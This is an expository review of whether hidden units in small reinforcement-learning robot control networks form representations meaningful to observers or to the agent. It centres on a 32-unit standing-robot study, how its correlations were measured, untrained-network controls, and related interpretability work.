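# Do small networks trained by sensorimotor reinforcement learning form meaningful units, and meaningful to whom?

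## Small agents, hidden units and two senses of "meaningful"

Sensorimotor reinforcement learning trains an artificial neural network to control a real or simulated body by trial and error. The network receives sensor readings and sends movement commands, and each command is followed by a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Over thousands of attempts, a training program adjusts the network so that its commands lead to more reward. Researchers examining trained networks have sometimes found single artificial neurons whose activity tracks something a person can name, such as the body's height or an approaching fall. A person can then interpret a neuron's activity as "height". Whether that activity means height, or anything at all, to the machine is a separate question and harder to test.

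### The sensorimotor loop and the policy network

An agent here is a network together with the body whose actions it chooses. Reinforcement learning textbooks usually count the body as part of the environment, but including it in the agent helps with questions about meaning. At each time step, the network turns sensor readings into an action, the action moves the body, and the sensors read the body's new state. Ozturkcu, Ugur and Oztop (2020), in *High-level representations through unconstrained sensorimotor learning*, ran this loop fifty times a second on a simulated robot with three joints. The network took in six readings, the angle and angular velocity of each joint, and put out three torques, one per joint. Each attempt lasted at most two seconds, or 100 turns of the loop.

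A robot's actions affect its next inputs, whereas a program that classifies photographs gets the same next photograph whether or not it makes a mistake. A robot that pushes too hard at the knee gets its next readings from a body that is already tipping over, and one that always falls within half a second never collects readings from standing. The loop also links quantities such as height, torque and elapsed time, which change together as the robot stands up, so a neuron that tracks one will tend to track the others.

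The policy network is the part that maps readings to actions. In the robot just described it had a single hidden layer of 32 units between the six inputs and the three outputs, which makes 192 connections into the hidden layer and 96 out of it. A unit is one artificial neuron in a hidden layer, and its activity is a single number at each moment:

$$h_j = f(w_{j1}s_1 + w_{j2}s_2 + \dots + w_{j6}s_6 + b_j)$$

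Here $s_1$ to $s_6$ are the readings, each $w$ is the weight of one connection, $b_j$ is a constant that shifts the unit's threshold, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. One common choice of $f$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Another leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Without the nonlinearity $f$, the hidden layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave a small example of a task that requires hidden units, which is deciding whether a row of six on-off inputs reads the same from either end. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so adding up the inputs cannot detect it. Their trained network solved the problem with two hidden units. Within each unit, mirror-image inputs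 had weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the sizes for the three pairs were in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical row cancels to zero. Any other row switches on one of the two units, which then suppresses the output. The two units have opposite weights, so each comes on for only half of the 56 asymmetrical rows, and the label "asymmetry" fits the pair better than it fits either unit.

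### How reward changes the weights

For every row of inputs, Rumelhart and colleagues could supply the correct output. A robot learning to stand has no such teacher, since nobody knows the right torque for each moment. Actor-critic methods get round this with two networks. The policy network is the actor. The critic is a second network that estimates how much future reward to expect from the present state. During training the program does not use the policy network's output directly; it draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on that output. Some of these actions turn out better than the critic's estimate and some worse, and the weights of the policy network move accordingly. In its standard form the rule, known as a policy gradient, is:

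$$\nabla U(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(u_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)}\big)\left(\sum_{k=t}^{H-1}R\big(s_k^{(i)},u_k^{(i)}\big)-V_\phi\big(s_t^{(i)}\big)\right)$$

$U(\theta)$ is the expected total reward of a policy network with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla U(\theta)$ is the change in weights that would raise it fastest. The program averages over $m$ attempts, numbered $i$, each with $H$ time steps, numbered $t$. At step $t$, the state is $s_t$ and the action is $u_t$. The policy chooses that action with probability $\pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in weights that would make the action more likely. In the large bracket, $R$ is the reward at each step from $t$ to the end of the attempt, and $V_\phi(s_t)$ is the estimate of a critic with weights $\phi$. The action becomes more likely if the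 bracket is positive, which means that things went better than expected, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the program happened to draw a knee torque above the network's output, and the attempt went well. The rule then raises the output slightly for similar readings. To do this, back-propagation, the procedure in the 1986 paper, works backward through the connections to the hidden layer. The weights leading into a hidden unit change in proportion to how far the outputs need to move and how strongly that unit affects them, so if a unit has no influence on the outputs, its incoming weights don't change. Training therefore shapes what a unit responds to only through the unit's effect on movement, and some theories of meaning rely heavily on this fact.

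The critic learns separately, by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the reward the agent collected. Ozturkcu and colleagues gave their critic two hidden layers, of 16 and 32 units. After training, the critic is not used to choose actions, so a critic unit that tracked an approaching fall would not affect how the agent moves, even if that label fitted it well.

The rule contains no target for any hidden unit. The programmer specifies a reward and a list of inputs, but never specifies that unit 7 should follow the height of the body. Rumelhart and colleagues defined hidden units as those whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task", and they said plainly that such units come to represent things. In their second example, they trained a network on facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a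 separate input, and six hidden units received the person's name. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the remaining four right. The inputs did not explicitly encode nationality, generation or branch of the family, but one of the six units came to mainly separate the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

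"English or Italian" is a label, a description that a human gives to a unit. But the same paper also describes the six units as holding each person in a distributed code, in which a pattern over many units carries the information and no single unit does. Both descriptions are correct, because one unit carried most of the information about nationality, while distinguishing Colin from his relatives took the whole group. Forty years later, *ConceptTracer* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting trained networks, still lists as a central question whether individual neurons respond strongly to single concepts. It links the idea to neuroscience's "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. It is probably better to ask this question about one piece of information at a time than about a whole network.

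### Why researchers keep the networks small

With 32 units and 100 time steps, a complete record of one attempt is 3,200 numbers, which fit on a page as 32 curves. An experimenter can silence every unit in turn with 32 reruns, and every pair with 496. With 256 units, there are 32,640 pairs. Ozturkcu and colleagues kept both of their networks small to avoid redundancy. When several units do the same job, the record is harder to read, and silencing any one of them may change very little.

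"Small" networks in this literature have from tens of hidden units to a few hundred. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three layers of 64 units to land a simulated spacecraft. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two layers of 64 units to balance a pole on a cart and two layers of 256 to play the video game Pong, and gives interpretability as the reason for choosing smaller or more structured networks. Some much larger networks are useful comparisons, such as those of the chess program AlphaZero and an agent that learned the platform game CoinRun from pixels.

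It is less clear whether small networks are also easier to understand unit by unit. Jiang and colleagues compared several sizes and found that wider networks earned about the same reward, but their units matched human concepts less closely. They attributed this to knowledge being spread over more units, and chose their network's size partly for this reason. That choice is sensible for demonstrating a method, but the nameable units they reported are partly a result of it, so they are little evidence of how common such units are in networks not selected for legibility.

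In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering trained networks, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda advises newcomers to study the smallest model that works, though he holds this view weakly. A small network may have to pack several features into the same units, and small image models have generally been harder to interpret than larger ones. He also warns that some simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, may be too trivial for researchers to learn much from them.

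### Reading a state, and having a use for it

A strip made of two different metals bends as it warms. The University of Maryland's physics demonstration *I1-18* shows students such strips in a thermometer and a furnace thermostat. In the thermometer, the bend moves a pointer, which has no further effect unless someone reads it. In the thermostat, the bend works a switch. *Bimetallic strip*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), describes how the strip closes a circuit to start the furnace when the house has cooled far enough below the chosen temperature, then opens the circuit when the house has warmed up. An observer can read the temperature off either strip, but only the thermostat itself uses the bend, to turn the furnace on and off.

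The two can also differ within one device. In the UCSB thermostat, a short wire under the strip heats it slightly above room temperature while the furnace runs, so that the furnace stops a little early and the house does not overheat. An observer who had labelled the strip's bend "room temperature" would find the label slightly off and might blame a poor sensor, though the offset is right for running the furnace.

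None of this proves that the strip stands for temperature in the thermostat's own operation. Having an effect cannot be enough, because the current in the circuit has effects too, and few people would say that it stands for anything. Suppose someone holds a candle under the strip in a cold house, and the furnace stays off. One person will call this an error about the room. Another will answer that the strip was warm, the switch responded to a warm strip, and things went wrong only from the householder's point of view. The hard part of the subject is working out what would have to be true of a system for the first person to be right. The two disagree about what this report calls content for the agent, which is what a unit's activity stands for in the agent's own operation, whether or not an observer has labelled it.

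Roboticists met the same difficulty before anyone was training networks like these. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, asked whether a robot's representations belong to the robot, its designer or an observer. One of his cases was AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen. Viewers saw figures arranged in depth, but the program was following simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough free space. On Clancey's account, the viewers attributed the depth to the pictures. Training removes much of the designer's contribution, because nobody writes the hidden units by hand, but the designers of the squatting robot still chose joint angles as its inputs and a reward that rises with the height of its head.

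### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks*, where Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter (2021) were building a network whose concepts would drive its own actions. They named the study by Ozturkcu and colleagues as possibly the closest to their own, since it had asked whether neurons "meaningful (for a human)" could emerge in small networks during sensorimotor reinforcement learning, but they added that "the semantics of the developed representations for the agent itself had not been addressed."

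They did not argue the point further there, but their introduction suggests what they meant. They borrow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that a sign involves three things: the sign itself, the object it refers to, and an interpretant, which is the sign's effect on whoever interprets it. When an experimenter looks at a unit's activity and thinks "height", the interpretant is in the experimenter. It is an open question whether there is also an interpretant inside the sensorimotor loop.

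Ozturkcu and colleagues would probably not have objected. They trained their 32-unit network to bring the robot from a squat to a stand and found units whose activity varied with the height of the robot's body. They claimed that such activity could serve as raw material for symbols, and left it to future work to show how additional circuits might use it for planning. But the original network already uses the activity of all 32 hidden units, which its three output units turn into torques fifty times a second. So it makes sense to ask whether that activity has content for the agent even without a planning circuit.

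Getting from "this unit's activity rises with the body" to "this unit means height to the agent" takes several inferences, any of which can fail. An observer has to choose a label, measure how well it fits, and check whether a rival label fits as well. A close fit doesn't show that the unit affects what the agent does, so experimenters test this by silencing the unit (ablation) or setting its activity from outside (stimulation). If silencing one unit changes nothing, the role may be spread across many units, or the label may describe nothing the network uses. Even a unit with a proven role in movement may mean nothing to the agent if meaning requires more than a role. Some theories require that training selected the unit for what it does, and others that the agent have needs of its own. Many also require that the unit be able to misrepresent, or stand for something that is not the case. Ozturkcu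 and colleagues chose labels and measured correlations but did not silence any units.

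## A 32-unit network that learned to stand up

Ozturkcu and colleagues wanted to know whether anything like a symbol would appear in a network not designed to produce one. In most earlier work on robots and symbols, researchers either supplied the symbols and taught the robot to connect them to its sensor readings, or built networks that push learning toward discrete categories. Ozturkcu's team instead trained a plain network on a single movement, rising from a squat, and examined its hidden units. They had an evolutionary reason to expect symbol-like activity. Nervous systems tend to reuse old circuits, so if learning to move produces such activity, newer circuits could have taken it over for planning.

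### The robot and its training

The simulated robot is a chain of three rigid links (lower leg, upper leg and torso) that pivots on the ground and measures 1.61 metres at full stretch. It succeeds when its head stays above 1.5 metres for at least 0.2 seconds. To make this harder, the researchers added a backward push that grows with the speed of the rise:

$$F = C \cdot v_{\text{com}}, \qquad C = 300$$

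Here $v_{\text{com}}$ is the vertical velocity, in metres per second, of the centre of mass, the average position of the body's mass. The force is in newtons, so rising at half a metre per second produces a push of 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15-kilogram load. The push drops to zero when the body stops moving up or down, so the robot has to brace against a force that fades as it nears standing. The researchers chose these values to match an experiment they were running on how people adapt to similar disturbances.

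At each time step the reward depends only on the height $h$ of the head, in metres:

$$r(h) = \left(\frac{h}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 \text{ for } h > 0, \qquad r(h) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The robot earns a reward of about 0.56 per step when its head is half a metre high and about 1.56 when its head is 1.5 metres high. An attempt ends early if the head drops below half a metre or a joint turns through 180 degrees. Falling has no separate penalty, but a robot that has fallen earns no more reward.

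A training run lasted 20,000 attempts, and the random variation in the torques shrank by 0.1 per cent at each update. The researchers repeated the training 20 times. The robot learned to stand every time, and its reward rose along much the same curve.

### Units that follow the body's height

After training, the researchers switched off the random variation and recorded single attempts. For each hidden unit they computed the linear correlation between its activity and the height of the centre of mass:

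$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(y_t - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the unit's activity at step $t$, $y_t$ is the height, and the bars mark averages over the attempt. A value of 1 means that activity and height lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

On average, 6 of the 32 units had a correlation above 0.95 with the height of the centre of mass, and 15 had one above 0.75. For its vertical velocity, 8 units were above 0.75, 21 were between 0.30 and 0.75, and the remaining 3 were lower. If we take these averages at face value, at least 12 of the 15 units that correlated above 0.75 with height also correlated with velocity to some degree, so "height" is an incomplete label for most of them.

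The small spread across the 20 repeats strengthens the study because it rules out a result that depended on one lucky network. But all 20 runs shared the same body, inputs and movement, and any effect of these would repeat just as reliably.

### An untrained unit that passes the same test

The height of the centre of mass is a fixed function of the joint angles, and the joint angles are inputs to the network. If each angle is measured from the link below, with the first measured from the ground, then

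$$y = c_1 \sin\theta_1 + c_2 \sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2) + c_3 \sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3)$$

where the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend only on the lengths and masses of the links. The network therefore receives everything that determines height before it has learned anything. A single unit cannot compute this sum exactly, but it doesn't need to do so to correlate with it.

This is easy to check with a simpler body, a single rod of length 1 that is hinged at the ground and swings up from 30 degrees to vertical. The height of its tip is $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the rod's angle from the ground in radians. An untrained hidden unit with a weight of 1 on the angle and no threshold has activity $\tanh\theta$, a common S-shaped function.

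| Angle | Height, sin θ | Untrained unit, tanh θ |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.781 |
| 75° | 0.966 | 0.864 |
| 90° | 1.000 | 0.917 |

The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.998. The raw angle, with no unit involved, correlates with height at about 0.965. Both would pass the 0.95 threshold, although nothing has learned to represent height in either case.

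The example doesn't prove that the trained units are equally meaningless. A random unit in the real network would mix six inputs, some of them velocities, and many such mixtures would track height poorly. An untrained network might have two, six or ten units above 0.95. Without that count, it is hard to say how much of the result is due to learning.

The problem is worse because the robot makes only one movement. It rises during roughly the first half-second and then stays near standing height, so any unit whose activity rises smoothly will correlate strongly with height. The researchers measured the height of the centre of mass but rewarded the height of the head. Over five evenly spaced head heights from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the reward correlates with head height at about 0.997. The correlations therefore give little evidence against labelling these units "current reward" instead of "height".

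### Controls that would help

The most direct control is to feed the same recorded states to networks with random weights and count again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test. The title recalls a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The test compares a score from the trained network, $T_{\text{obs}}$, with the scores $T_b$ of $B$ untrained networks of the same shape:

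$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The symbol $\#$ stands for the number of untrained networks that score at least as well as the trained one. For the standing robot, the score could be the number of units above 0.95, which is 6 for the trained network. If none of 100 untrained networks reached 6, $\hat p$ would be 1/101, or about 0.01, and chance would be a poor explanation for the trained network's score. If 30 did, $\hat p$ would be 31/101, or about 0.31, and the score would be no evidence of learning.

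This control can overturn a result that looks secure. *Dead Salmons* tests whether a probe (a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activity) can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using the activity of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. But when probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, a trained model's final layers clearly beat the randomised ones, although much of the geography was already present in the input.

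*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison with a simulated robot arm that learns to pick up objects. Some of the policy networks received raw camera images. Others received a short code that a separate network had learned to extract from such images, and passed it through layers of 32 and 64 units. McInroe and colleagues plotted the hidden activity from three successful attempts in three dimensions and coloured each point by its reward. In both kinds of trained network, states with similar rewards lay close together. Among the untrained networks, only the one that received the short code showed a similar pattern, and it also did so under four other ways of choosing the random weights.

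They judged these plots by eye and looked at whole layers, so the result doesn't support exact conclusions about single units. It does suggest that an untrained version of the standing robot's network would probably look orderly too, because the robot's six joint readings are about as compact and well organised as inputs can be.

Training can change how units respond even when units of the same kind exist before training. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that an untrained vision network already had many units selective for the number of items in an image, and a third of these preferred empty images. But the average responses of the untrained network's number-selective units varied more than those of the trained network's, and their preferences clustered toward the smallest and largest numbers. Comparisons between trained and untrained networks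 should therefore include how the units respond as well as how many pass a threshold.

Varied movements would help in a different way, by separating height from the joint angles that produce it. The robot's upper leg and torso are both 0.61 metres long, so tipping either one to 30 degrees above the horizontal, with the other and the lower leg upright, puts the head 1.305 metres off the ground. A unit that tracks head height would be equally active in both postures and a unit that tracks knee angle would not, but one practised movement probably never includes both postures.

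A third option is partial correlation, which measures what remains of the link between a unit $a$ and height $y$ after subtracting what a third quantity $x$ predicts about each of them:

$$\rho_{ay \cdot x} = \frac{\rho_{ay} - \rho_{ax}\,\rho_{yx}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{ax}^2)(1 - \rho_{yx}^2)}}$$

Partial correlation is a weaker control than it looks. In the rod example, controlling for the angle still leaves a partial correlation of about 0.99, because the method removes only straight-line relationships and the two curves flatten in the same way as the rod nears vertical. An untrained unit would therefore pass the control. Partial correlation is more useful once the movements vary enough to separate height from head position, reward and torque.

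Ozturkcu and colleagues report none of these three controls. They stored the state and every unit's output at each time step, so they could have run the comparison with untrained networks on those records with almost no extra work.

### Grouping units by their response

Correlation requires the researcher to pick a quantity in advance. For the paper's second analysis, the researchers instead sorted the 32 units' activity curves from an attempt into groups of similar shape. They used k-means, which starts with a chosen number of provisional average curves, assigns each unit to the nearest one, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. A variant called X-means also determines the number of groups, splitting a group in two when the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra group.

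Over the whole movement, the number of groups fell from about 10 early in training to 3. The researchers had set X-means to look for between 3 and 16 groups, so it could not have found fewer than 3. The units may have formed two groups, or a continuous range with no real divisions. When the researchers divided the movement into the first half-second, the middle second and the final half-second, the number settled at about 5 in each phase.

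The average curves looked much alike after 2,500 training attempts, began to separate at around 10,000 and were clearly distinct by 20,000. This change is the paper's best evidence that learning matters, because it comes from comparing the network with earlier versions of itself.

Even so, two other things changed along with the weights. The robot moved differently at each stage, and a unit's activity over time can change with its inputs even if its weights stay fixed. Also, when the robot fell, the researchers recorded zeros for all units until the end of the two seconds. Networks from early in training let the robot fall sooner, so their units would have had less time to differ. Feeding the inputs recorded during one movement through the saved weights from each stage would remove both problems.

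### "Stability" and "keeping balance"

The average curves went up and down in the middle phase, as the network corrected the robot's posture, and were almost flat in the final phase. Ozturkcu and colleagues suggested that the alternating pattern may represent the concept of "keeping balance" and that the constant output can represent "stability".

They also describe the flat output as counteracting gravity, which suggests a plainer reading. A body that leans slightly needs a steady torque to hold it up. If the robot's 32.44-kilogram torso leans 5 degrees from vertical, with its mass centred halfway along, the hip has to supply about 8.5 newton-metres for as long as the lean lasts. The hidden units drive the torques, so their activity has to hold steady as well. On this reading, the units are producing the torque needed at that moment, and "stability" describes the resulting posture.

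An untrained network would show the same flatness. The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the present readings. When the robot stands nearly still, those readings barely change, so every unit is nearly constant, even if its weights are random. The label therefore fits all 32 units whenever the robot is still and cannot distinguish some of them from the rest.

It is also hard to treat a flat or alternating curve as a representation inside this network. The output units receive one number from each hidden unit at each time step, and nothing in the network holds the earlier values, so they cannot detect that a number has stayed the same for half a second or has been going up and down. An observer with the full recording can see the pattern. Another circuit with a memory could perhaps use it too, but the model has no such circuit.

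An experimenter could test the two readings against each other by holding the robot still in a half-squat, a posture it never learned to maintain, and recording the units' activity. If a unit tracks stability, its activity should be the same as in standing. If it contributes to the torque that opposes gravity, its activity should change, since a bent posture needs different torques.

### A weaker push and a fall

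In the last experiment, the researchers lowered the constant $C$ from 300 to 290 without retraining the network. Although this weakened the backward push by about 3 per cent, the robot could no longer keep its balance, probably because the network had learned to lean into a push of one particular strength and had no input that gave it $C$ directly.

During the first two phases the units behaved much as before. In the final phase, as the body began to sink, they fell into five groups:

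- Thirteen units stayed nearly quiet, with a slight increase toward the end.
- Seven decreased along with the height of the centre of mass, but more sharply.
- Eight decreased in a similar way, later and by a smaller amount.
- Four units, in two groups, increased as the height began to drop.

Ozturkcu and colleagues proposed that the activity of the last four units could predict a fall and serve as a symbol for it, which they wrote as "now falling down!"

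The early warning comes from the network's inputs. Three of them are angular velocities, and a body that starts to sink gains speed before it loses much height. After accelerating downward at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, it is moving at 0.2 metres per second but has dropped only one centimetre. Any unit with enough weight on the velocities will therefore react before the height visibly changes. This reaction can still be useful to the robot, but it doesn't require the network to have learned anything about falls. Such learning would be surprising anyway, because the fall appeared only after training had ended.

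It is also unclear why the four rising units deserve the label more than the seven that dropped sharply. Both groups provide information that the body is going down. People expect an alarm to turn on, but a unit whose activity falls can drive an output just as well through a negative weight. The rising units may also simply be active whenever the body is low. The squat at the start of each attempt would help to distinguish low from falling, because the body is low then but not falling. If the four units are already active in the squat, "low" is the better label.

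Ablation and stimulation could test whether these units help counter the fall. If silencing them during an ordinary attempt made the robot less steady, that would show they have a role in balance, whatever that role is best called.

### What the group did next

Ozturkcu submitted a master's thesis under the same title in March 2021 and drew the same conclusion. Ugur and Oztop then took part in *High-level Features for Resource Economy and Fast Learning in Skill Transfer* (Ahmetoglu, Ugur and colleagues, 2021), a study that comes closer to the planning circuits the original paper had left for future work. They trained a larger network to steer a simulated robot arm around an obstacle using only camera images, and recorded the 512 units of its last hidden layer over 100 episodes instead of a single attempt. The best match between any unit and a joint angle was 0.69. The best match was 0.35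 both for the distance between the arm's tip and its goal and for whether an obstacle blocked the path.

These figures are far below 0.95, as expected if a single repeated movement had inflated the earlier ones. But this network was also larger and did not receive the joint angles as inputs, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even with 100 episodes, some labels could not be separated. One unit was the best match for the second, third and fourth joints, and another for both the first and the sixth, probably because the arm moved only in a flat plane and its joints turned together.

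Ahmetoglu and colleagues concluded that the information was mostly spread over many units, so they extracted features from the whole layer. They used slow feature analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units' activities that change as slowly as possible. They gave 100 of these features to a second network that had to steer around an obstacle of a different shape. In layouts it had not seen before, this network got further toward the goal than one that received all 512 original activities. The difference was significant with 100 and 200 training layouts (p = 0.022 and p = 0.041) but not with 50 (p = 0.082). The second network therefore benefited from what the first had learned, but it used combinations of units extracted by a statistical procedure, and it used them for steering rather than planning.

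Ugur and Oztop have since become more cautious about finding symbols by clustering. *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, a survey by Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues, lists the standing robot among studies that look for categories without supervision, and says that symbol-like responses "might emerge" in such a system. It warns that clustering doesn't guarantee symbols that are useful to a planner. Ugur and Oztop's more recent systems build the symbols in. In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) use a layer whose outputs can only be 0 or 1, train it to predict what an action will do to an object, and plan with the codes it learns. None of these later articles compares the standing robot's 32 units with an untrained network or uses them to plan.

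## Other agents in which nameable units or patterns appeared

The standing robot's network received everything that determines the body's height, so a unit could track height without learning much. A nameable unit is better evidence of learning when the labelled quantity can't easily be read from the current inputs, for example because it must be extracted from a camera image or depends on earlier events. Researchers have found such units and patterns in several other agents, and some of their studies included comparisons that the standing-robot study lacks.

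### From raw sensors to motors

Katsunari Shibata, a roboticist at Oita University in Japan, has trained networks of this kind since the 1990s. His group fed raw sensor signals into a single network, took motor commands from its outputs and let reward shape everything in between. Engineers usually divide a robot's software into modules for recognition, planning and control. In *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Shibata (2017) objected that the designer then has to decide what information passes between the modules, which requires understanding the whole system first.

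Shibata, Okabe and Ito (2001), in *Direct-Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Using a Layered Neural Network*, trained a network on a simulated mobile robot with visual sensors. One task required stereo vision and the other required steering around an obstacle. The hidden layer came to represent space abstractly, although the researchers had supplied no knowledge about space. Each visual cell covers one part of the scene, so the inputs already divide space into local pieces, which the researchers found made learning faster and more stable. Some of the order in the hidden layer may therefore have come from the inputs, as it probably did in the standing robot.

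Shibata and Ito (2003), in *Hidden representation after reinforcement learning of hand reaching movement*, trained a network to reach with an arm whose length varied, to simulate picking up a tool. Its hidden units showed two kinds of response that neuroscientists had recorded in neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex. One kind of neuron responded to a larger part of the visual field when the monkey held a tool, and the other responded to an area that moved with the hand, even when an opaque plate hid the hand. The neuroscientists had linked such neurons to body image, while Shibata and Ito hypothesized that they help to produce the critic's estimate of future reward. The same activity could therefore be labelled "my arm is longer now" or "the target is within reach".

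*Hand-eye coordination in robot arm reaching task by reinforcement learning* (1999) describes a robot that learned to reach a target it could detect only by vision, with a reward only when its hand arrived. The hidden units did not represent the target's position independently of the hand's, although a person describing the task would probably begin with those two positions. The right torques depend on both positions together, so nothing in the reward favoured representing them separately.

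### Two units that marked the stage of a task

In *Emergence of Discrete and Abstract State Representation through Reinforcement Learning*, Sawatsubashi, Samusudin and Shibata (2013) trained an agent to push a button to open a door, go through to the next room, do the same again and collect a reward in the third room. The agent's network was recurrent, so hidden activity fed back into it at the next time step and gave it a memory that the standing robot's network lacked. After training, two hidden units marked the stage of the task that the agent had reached. Their activity was discrete, although the inputs varied continuously. It also did not depend on the pattern in which the doors opened, a useful control because it separated the stage of the task from one particular sequence of events.

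It did not separate the stage from the expected reward, which also rises as the agent gets closer to the third room. The training method, Actor-Q, has the network produce both Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each discrete action would bring, and actor outputs, which set the continuous movements. When Sawatsubashi and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network for each kind of output, the results suggested that the stage units had formed to produce suitable Q-values. "Second room" and "one more door before the reward" may therefore describe the same activity. But unlike a critic's estimate, Q-values help to choose actions after training, so these units could affect what the agent did.

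Shibata co-authored that study, but he later warned against reading too much into such names. He preferred to say that "functions" emerge, and wrote that a function has no clear location in the network and is "just a label for us to understand through our consciousness." In one of his examples, an agent had to catch a moving object that often became invisible. The agent moved to the front of its range, waited, then moved back alongside the object and caught it, even if the object had changed direction while out of sight. "Prediction" is a reasonable name for what the whole agent does, but the network need not contain a prediction unit. Shibata also reported that "thinking" and symbol processing, which he took to require several internal steps in a row, had not yet appeared in his group's networks.

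### Hunger without a hunger sensor

Memory is easier to examine in the task from *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (Cho, Lee and Yoon, 2021). A simulated animal earns a reward of 1 for every time step it survives. At each step it receives an image of a handwritten digit, which stands for a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and it can stay, run or eat. Each class has two digits, such as 6 and 7 for a predator, so the animal can't group the images by appearance alone.

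The animal also has levels of hunger and sickness, each between 0 and 1, and it may die if either goes above 0.7. Running adds 0.15 to hunger and 0.1 to sickness. Eating prey resets hunger to zero and adds 0.05 to sickness, while rotten food adds 0.25. The agent receives the true levels only at the first step, and has to keep track of them after that.

The network compresses each image into four numbers. A recurrent part with two hidden layers of 64 units then produces two more numbers from its own previous output, the previous image code and the previous action. A final part, with 64 hidden units, uses all six numbers to estimate the value of each action. Cho and colleagues compared this agent with two others, one that always received the true levels and one that never did. They also trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from the four-number code and tested it on new images.

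| True hunger and sickness levels | Average survival | Classes read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | About 40 steps | 95.3% |
| At the first step only | Close to 40 steps | 93.6% |
| Never | Under 20 steps | 75.6% |

Over 200 test episodes, the recurrent part's two outputs had average correlations of 0.977 with hunger and 0.945 with sickness. These correlations are more impressive than the standing robot's because the current image contains no information about hunger. Judging from the survival figures, the agent also appears to benefit from tracking both levels.

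But the wiring made these labels likely. At the first step, the final part receives the true levels of hunger and sickness through the same two inputs that later carry the recurrent part's outputs. It therefore learns to treat one input as hunger and the other as sickness, and the recurrent part has to supply numbers in the same format. Cho and colleagues never trained those outputs to match the true levels, but they did provide one output for each quantity they hoped to find. If the true levels had entered through separate inputs, each output might have carried a mixture of hunger and sickness and worked just as well.

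The last row of the table bears on meaning for the agent. That network received the same kind of images and had the same image layers and reward, but its code separated the classes much less well. Cho and colleagues thought it had probably failed to make sense of its environment. The network may also have had less use for some distinctions, such as that between prey and rotten food, because it could not track the sickness that rotten food causes. Its shorter lives would also have changed its training experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate usefulness as the cause.

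*Reward-dependent sensory coding in free-energy-based reinforcement learning* also describes an agent that received raw images of handwritten digits. Its code for the images depended on reward too, but consisted of patterns distributed over the hidden units.

### Doors in a simulated tower

Viviane Clay and her colleagues at the University of Osnabrück studied an agent with much richer inputs. It moves through Obstacle Tower, a simulated 3D maze of randomly generated rooms, and has to find the door to the next level. Each camera image has 84,672 numbers. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and two layers of 256 units reduce these numbers to 256 activities. The network uses these activities to choose among 54 combinations of walking, turning, moving the camera and jumping.

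*Learning Semantically Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment*, the project page, reports that the first agent, which was rewarded for making progress in the maze, reached level 8 on average. The image-processing unit most correlated with the agent's estimate of future reward spiked when the agent went through level doors or obtained other rewards. Many of the images that activated it showed doors or the blue spheres that give the agent more time. The unit could be labelled "door" or "reward coming", but only the second label also covers the spheres. The rest of the layer was harder to summarise. The top three patterns of activity accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation, and the top 20 for only 86 per cent.

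In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) then replaced the game's rewards with curiosity. A second network learned to predict the result of each action and to infer each action from the states before and after it. The agent earned more reward when these predictions were wrong. Doors remained useful because they led to rooms that the second network couldn't yet predict, but nothing in the training identified an object as a door.

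In 8,400 recorded frames, an average of 8 of the 256 units (3.15 per cent) were active at a time, and 91 per cent of the units were active at least once. The researchers had not trained the network for sparse activity, as Numenta's *Viviane Clay on Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (2020) notes about Clay's earlier work.

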